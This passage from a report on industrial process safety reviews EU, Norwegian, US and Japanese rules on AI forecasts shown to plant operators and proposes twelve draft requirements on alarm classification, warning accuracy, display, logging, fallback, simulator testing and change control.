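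The overheating forecast for reactor R-201, at a chemical plant, isn't on the list of uses. It could still be high-risk as a safety component of the reactor vessel, if it is intended to be part of the vessel and the vessel is pressure equipment that an outside body has to assess. If a software company sells the same forecast for the whole plant, it may not be part of any product. The vendor could also describe it as a way to save batches. Under a rule the European Union added in 2026, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance", performance or convenience is not a safety component. The rule has an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but the vendor could reply that R-201's independent shutdown works whatever the forecast shows.

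So the law mostly goes by the purpose the provider declares, while the danger depends on how operators use the output. The Act does cover some changes of use, and a plant that turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one can become its legal provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then help with documents and testing, unless it clearly specified that the product should not be changed in this way. Plants should probably check for such a clause before relying on a forecast.

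The European Commission put the draft classification guidelines out for comment in May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not law, but inspectors will use them as a starting point.

### Machinery and offshore displays

The Machinery Regulation covers process-plant equipment such as pumps and compressors. AI safety components in machinery were also due to face the AI Act's full high-risk regime, but the July 2026 amendments removed them from it. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on logs, quality management and serious-incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects this to spare manufacturers a second conformity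 assessment.

Critics writing in Social Europe call the interval a two-year limbo for workers. That seems somewhat overstated, because other regulated products don't face the high-risk duties until the same day in 2028. The better objection is that if the Commission is late, machinery would have only the general safety requirements until it acted, whereas pressure equipment would come under the AI Act automatically on that day. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but nobody can require them to.

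Norway has the most direct rule on what a control-room screen should show, the four-sentence *§ 21 Human-machine interface and information presentation* from its offshore safety regulator, Havtil. Monitoring equipment must reduce the risk of mistakes that affect safety. The information must be correct, easy to understand and quick to take in, and the system must be sized for critical situations as well as normal ones. The rule isn't limited to particular technology, so it applies to a model's forecast as much as to a pressure gauge, although Havtil last changed it in 2014. It contains no numbers, so an inspector who finds 200 alerts an hour on a screen would have to argue that this is too many.

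### Guidance and drafts

In December 2025, CISA and eight other security agencies published joint voluntary guidance that is much more specific about models. The agencies ask infrastructure owners to find out where a model fails and to compare its false positives with the base rate of true ones. This is the right comparison for rare events, but the agencies don't suggest what result would be acceptable. In their fictional example, a generator project has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data must use no more than 80% of network bandwidth, but the only requirement for erroneous alarms is that they be "rare".

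The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. Models have improved a great deal in the year since. Alhazmi's model, for example, diagnosed simulated upsets well, with a separate program checking its actions. The advice still seems right for decisions that nothing else checks, because a plant that has just bought an assistant has no record of how often it is wrong about that plant's equipment. The advice is less useful for the products now on sale, many of which inform the operator and leave the decision to them.

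According to the same guidance, current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. The standards it lists for infrastructure owners cover the security of AI models and their supply chains, so they wouldn't help anyone decide how many forecasts an operator should see.

Japan tried to fill this gap early. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) adapts a general method for machine-learning quality to petroleum and chemical plants. A company first defines what the whole system must achieve, then derives what the model must achieve, and from that works out how strict to be about data, training and maintenance. One plant owner told the ministries that it would trust AI only with unimportant equipment, which may not need inspecting at all.

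One of the five worked examples is a model that detects trouble between 20 minutes and a few days ahead. Its alerts have to come early enough for staff to prevent an accident, and rarely enough that checking them doesn't take much time. These goals are sensible, but the summary gives no number for either. The example is also set at a low risk level, which requires thorough data on normal running but none on abnormal periods. This is realistic because plants have few accidents to learn from, but it means a developer can meet the requirement without knowing how many real events the model misses.

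ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the examples part was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026. The scope in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against AI. ISO/IEC (2024) describes the earlier report TR 5469 in similar terms, so the new specification may well leave the same gap for information that operators read.

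### Twelve draft requirements

The draft below combines the evidence and standards already discussed. No standards body has proposed it, and several of its numbers are judgements that a committee would want to test. It applies to any machine-learning output that can interrupt an operator, or that an operator relies on to prevent harm, whatever the vendor calls it.

1. **Classification.** The plant reviews each type of output and records whether it is an alarm, alert, prompt or notice, with its consequence, response and time available. Without this, a vendor can avoid review by calling everything an alert. *Test:* an inspector picks 20 model messages from the past month at random. Every one must trace back to an approved review.

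2. **Record.** Each output carries the nine fields described earlier, including the kind of claim, the deadline, the confidence and the model version. "Unknown" is a permitted value if the plant has a written rule for handling it. Filters and screens can't treat a forecast correctly if the facts about it are buried in a sentence. *Test:* software checks a month of records and finds no empty fields.

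3. **Notification rate.** The plant counts model notifications together with ordinary alarms, because the same person has to deal with both. It also counts the work they cause, since an unexplained anomaly score can take much longer to deal with than an ordinary alarm. At 80% of full workload, an operator has 480 seconds in every ten minutes for notifications. *Test:* engineers replay a year of data, including the worst upset. Whenever a model interrupts, the handling time of all notifications in the preceding ten minutes, including the new one, must come to 480 seconds or less. Items on the protected list in requirement 5 are exempt.

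4. **Share of true warnings.** The plant measures how many of each model's warnings are true, and how many events it misses, on its own equipment. A forecast can be an alarm only if more than half of its warnings are true, because in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues people consistently ignored alarms only when half or fewer were. *Test:* at least 15 of 20 warnings, from separate disturbances in a trial that the plant planned in advance, are true. A model that was right only half the time would pass about 2% of the time.

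5. **Suppression.** Models may group outputs or move them up the list, but only written rules may hide them. The plant keeps a short list of items that no filter may hide, merge or delay, and it logs everything else that a filter hides. Operators can't complain about a warning they never saw. *Test:* in a replay of three past upsets, every protected item reaches the screen, and each hidden item has a named rule and a log entry.

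6. **Prediction and measurement.** The screen distinguishes measured, estimated and predicted values by shape, line or wording, since colour already signals abnormal conditions. *Test:* each operator on the console sees 20 greyscale screenshots for five seconds each and labels the marked value correctly in at least 19.

7. **Data-quality marks.** If a bad input could change what the operator should do, the screen marks the output as doubtful or withholds it. Reassurances need the stricter rule, after Three Mile Island and Texas City. *Test:* on a copy of the system, engineers make each input bad in turn. The correct mark appears by the next update, and "no overheating forecast" never appears while a bad input could change that message.

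8. **Model failure.** The screen shows whether each model is running, outside its tested conditions, short of data, switched off or broken. An empty panel must never be able to mean both "no trouble" and "no model". *Test:* engineers stop the program, freeze its output and cut its data, one at a time. The right message replaces the forecast status within three missed updates, and any active deadline stays on the screen.

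9. **Logs.** The plant keeps inputs, outputs, screen contents, responses and the exact model for at least five years, so that investigators can compare rare operations such as startups. Vendors usually build some randomness into language models, so the log has to hold the generated text itself. *Test:* an engineer takes ten old entries at random and reconstructs what the operator saw in all ten. For models without randomness, rerunning them gives the same outputs.

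10. **Fallback.** The ordinary alarms and automatic protection must keep the risk acceptable when every model is off. Generated text can't be the only basis for a safety action. The plant also sets thresholds at which it goes back to running without a model, as CISA recommends. *Test:* the plant's risk analysis meets its target with no credit for any model, and nine in ten drill times for each operator response fit within the time that the ordinary alarm leaves.

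11. **Simulator testing.** Operators practise with right, wrong and missing forecasts, in an order they don't know. A test with only good forecasts would reward them for agreeing. *Test:* operators prevent the harm in all of 30 runs, or in at least 45 of 46. Either result supports a failure rate below 10%.

12. **Change control.** Retraining a model, moving its cut-off, or changing its data sources or instructions counts as a change to the plant. Last year's test results may not hold for this year's model. *Test:* the digital fingerprint of every running model and its settings matches an approval record, and each approval includes a repeat of the replay in requirement 3 and a fresh estimate of the share of true warnings.

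Requirement 4 would keep many forecasts of rare events from becoming alarms, because a plant could wait decades for 20 warnings. These forecasts can still serve as alerts that send someone to check a gauge, which is probably the right use for a warning that is correct 20% of the time. Fewer warnings would be enough if all of them were correct, since a model that is right half the time gets five out of five only 3% of the time. Honeywell's pilot at Port Arthur made five correct predictions, so it could have passed on that basis if it gave no false warnings.

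Completing thirty simulator runs without a failure is also a demanding test. A crew that fails 5% of the time, half the usually assumed rate, would pass it only about 21% of the time. The requirement therefore allows one failure in a longer series, and a committee might reasonably allow two or three.

### How much existing rules already cover

| Requirement | Closest existing text | Coverage | Where new text would fit |
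|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classification | IEC 62682 | Partly: requires review of alarms, not alerts | IEC 62682 |
| 2. Record | OPC UA alarm model | Partly: no general field for probability, deadline or model version | An OPC UA extension |
| 3. Notification rate | IEC 62682, EEMUA 191 | Partly: targets count alarms only | IEC 62682 |
| 4. True warnings | Joint guidance of the nine agencies | Not at all: advice without a limit | IEC 62682 |
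| 5. Suppression | IEC 62682 | Partly: alarms only | IEC 62682 |
| 6. Prediction and measurement | IEC 63303, Norway's § 21 | Partly: general principles | IEC 63303 |
| 7. Data-quality marks | OPC UA status codes, NE 107 | Partly: instruments, not models | IEC 63303 |
| 8. Model failure | AI Act, Article 14 | Partly: high-risk systems only | IEC 63303 |
| 9. Logs | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Partly: high-risk systems only, for six months | A new specification |
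| 10. Fallback | IEC 61511 | Wholly for automatic protection, partly for the operator's response | Guidance on IEC 61511 |
| 11. Simulator testing | US nuclear guidance on timed demonstrations | Not at all for most process plants | A new specification |
| 12. Change control | IEC 62682, IEC 63303 | Partly: alarms and displays, not retraining | Both standards |

The AI Act is also relevant to requirement 4, because Article 15 makes providers of high-risk systems declare how accurate those systems are. However, a provider can declare 99.9% accuracy for a model when only one in 1,500 of its warnings is true. A duty to declare the share of warnings that are true, at a stated base rate, would be more useful and no harder to meet.

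### Fixed numbers or goals

Norway's rule is a good argument for setting goals rather than fixed numbers. It has needed no amendment in over a decade, and a vendor can't satisfy it while the screen remains unreadable, as can happen with a numerical target. The monthly alarm target, for example, permits a seven-hour alarm flood. Fixed numbers also don't account for differences between simple and complicated units.

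A goal without a number is hard to enforce. Everyone can agree that alert frequencies should be reasonable, but that won't settle a dispute between an engineer who wants to raise a cut-off and a vendor who doesn't.

It would be better for a standard to specify the method of measurement and derive the limit from each plant's own data, as Requirement 3 does. For alarms that take 49 seconds, Requirement 3 gives the familiar flood limit of about ten in ten minutes. For the 19-second alarms in the second Louisiana State University experiment, it gives 25, close to the rate at which the operators there slowed down. One experiment isn't much to base a standard on, but the method gives a plausible limit for two quite different tasks, which a single fixed number couldn't do.

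The standard should still include some numbers as defaults, such as the 50% share of true warnings and the five years of logs. A plant could depart from a default if test results justified the change. The plant would have to provide that justification, since it has the data.

### One standard or one per sector

A water network and a refinery differ mainly in how quickly hazards develop. A reservoir may take hours to overflow, while R-201 can overheat in eight minutes, and Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic protection to cover roughly the first half hour. People who know the sector have to set the limits on response time and decide which hazards go on the protected list.

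Little else needs to vary between sectors. A frozen forecast looks the same in a waterworks and a power station, and vendors sell the same assistant to several industries. If each sector wrote its own record format, a vendor would need several versions of its software, and a site with both a boiler house and a chemical unit might need two of them. Sector rules also take time to write, as the machinery case shows.

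A minimum standard could have a common core with short sector annexes. The Japanese ministries offer a workable model, having taken a general method that also covered online shopping and automated driving and added examples and checklists for plants. European law is moving that way too, since the European Union now requires the Commission to request standards that would let a company comply with the AI Act and EU product law together.

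### A new standard or amendments

Seven of the twelve requirements extend rules that IEC 62682 or IEC 63303 already applies in some form to alarms or displays. Plants that follow those standards have a philosophy, a review procedure and people who know how to use them. Amending the standards would put the new rules where engineers already look. A separate AI standard would probably go to a separate team, so one group could be limiting alarms while another adds forecasts to the same screen.

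The timing also favours amendments. IEC 62682 is due to stay unchanged only until 2027, so proposals made now could reach the committee before it starts its next revision. Part of TS 22440 is still in draft two years after the project began, which shows how slow the alternative can be.

The main objection is that an alarm committee knows a great deal about rationalisation but may have nobody who can write a test for calibration or decide what counts as retraining. IEC 63303 is also only two years old, and its users won't welcome an early revision. It would be reasonable to amend the two standards to cover classification, rates, suppression and display, and to write one short specification for logs and simulator tests. The OPC Foundation's members could add the record format without waiting for either.

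A standard would bind a plant only if a regulator, an insurer or a contract referred to it. Contracts may be the quickest route, because a plant can write the requirements into its next purchase. CISA already advises infrastructure owners to negotiate for details of AI features, the ability to switch them off, and notice when a vendor finds signs that its product can give improper advice.

### The cost to small sites

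For a waterworks with four operators and one forecasting model with five types of output, the work might take about 130 hours in the first year, or more than three weeks of one engineer's time. Three people might each spend an hour reviewing each type of output, for a total of 15 hours. The replay might take 40 hours, the failure and data tests 20, the simulator runs 30 (30 half-hour runs with two people each) and the logs two hours a month. These are rough guesses, and they leave out the simulator itself, which the waterworks probably doesn't have.

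Some of this work takes almost as much effort at a small site as at a large one. A plant needs 30 runs to support a 10% failure rate whether it has four operators or forty, so each operator at the waterworks would do seven or eight runs, while most operators at the large plant would do one. Sites with the same equipment could pool their runs. The vendor could also test the record, the data marks and the failure messages once for all its customers.

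The share of warnings that are true has to be worked out for each plant, because it depends on the base rate of real events there. In the earlier example, where the model has a false-positive rate of 0.005%, 1.3% of warnings are true at a plant with two real events a day. At a plant with twenty, about 12% of the same model's warnings would be true, so a vendor's figure from one site is a poor guide to the share at another.

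A minimum standard would need to cover small companies, even though exempting them would be simpler, because a chlorine leak is no less dangerous at a waterworks with few staff. The EU gives small suppliers simpler documentation and lighter quality-management expectations, and the 2026 amendments extend this relief to somewhat larger ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the new limit at fewer than 750 employees, with a cap on turnover or assets. A supplier of that size could easily provide forecasts to a large refinery, so supplier size is a poor guide to the risk.

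It makes more sense to scale the duties to how the site uses the model. If the waterworks puts its forecasts in a list that never interrupts anyone, and claims no risk reduction from them, it could skip the rate limit, the trial of 20 warnings and the simulator runs. It would keep the requirements on the record, the display, data quality, model failure and change control, most of which the vendor can meet. Operators may come to rely on the list anyway, so the site should ask them once a year what they would look at first in an upset. If they name the forecast, the full set of requirements applies. A small site may not need a model at all, because an ordinary alarm on how fast a tank's level is rising also gives early warning, and the plant already has a procedure for reviewing it.
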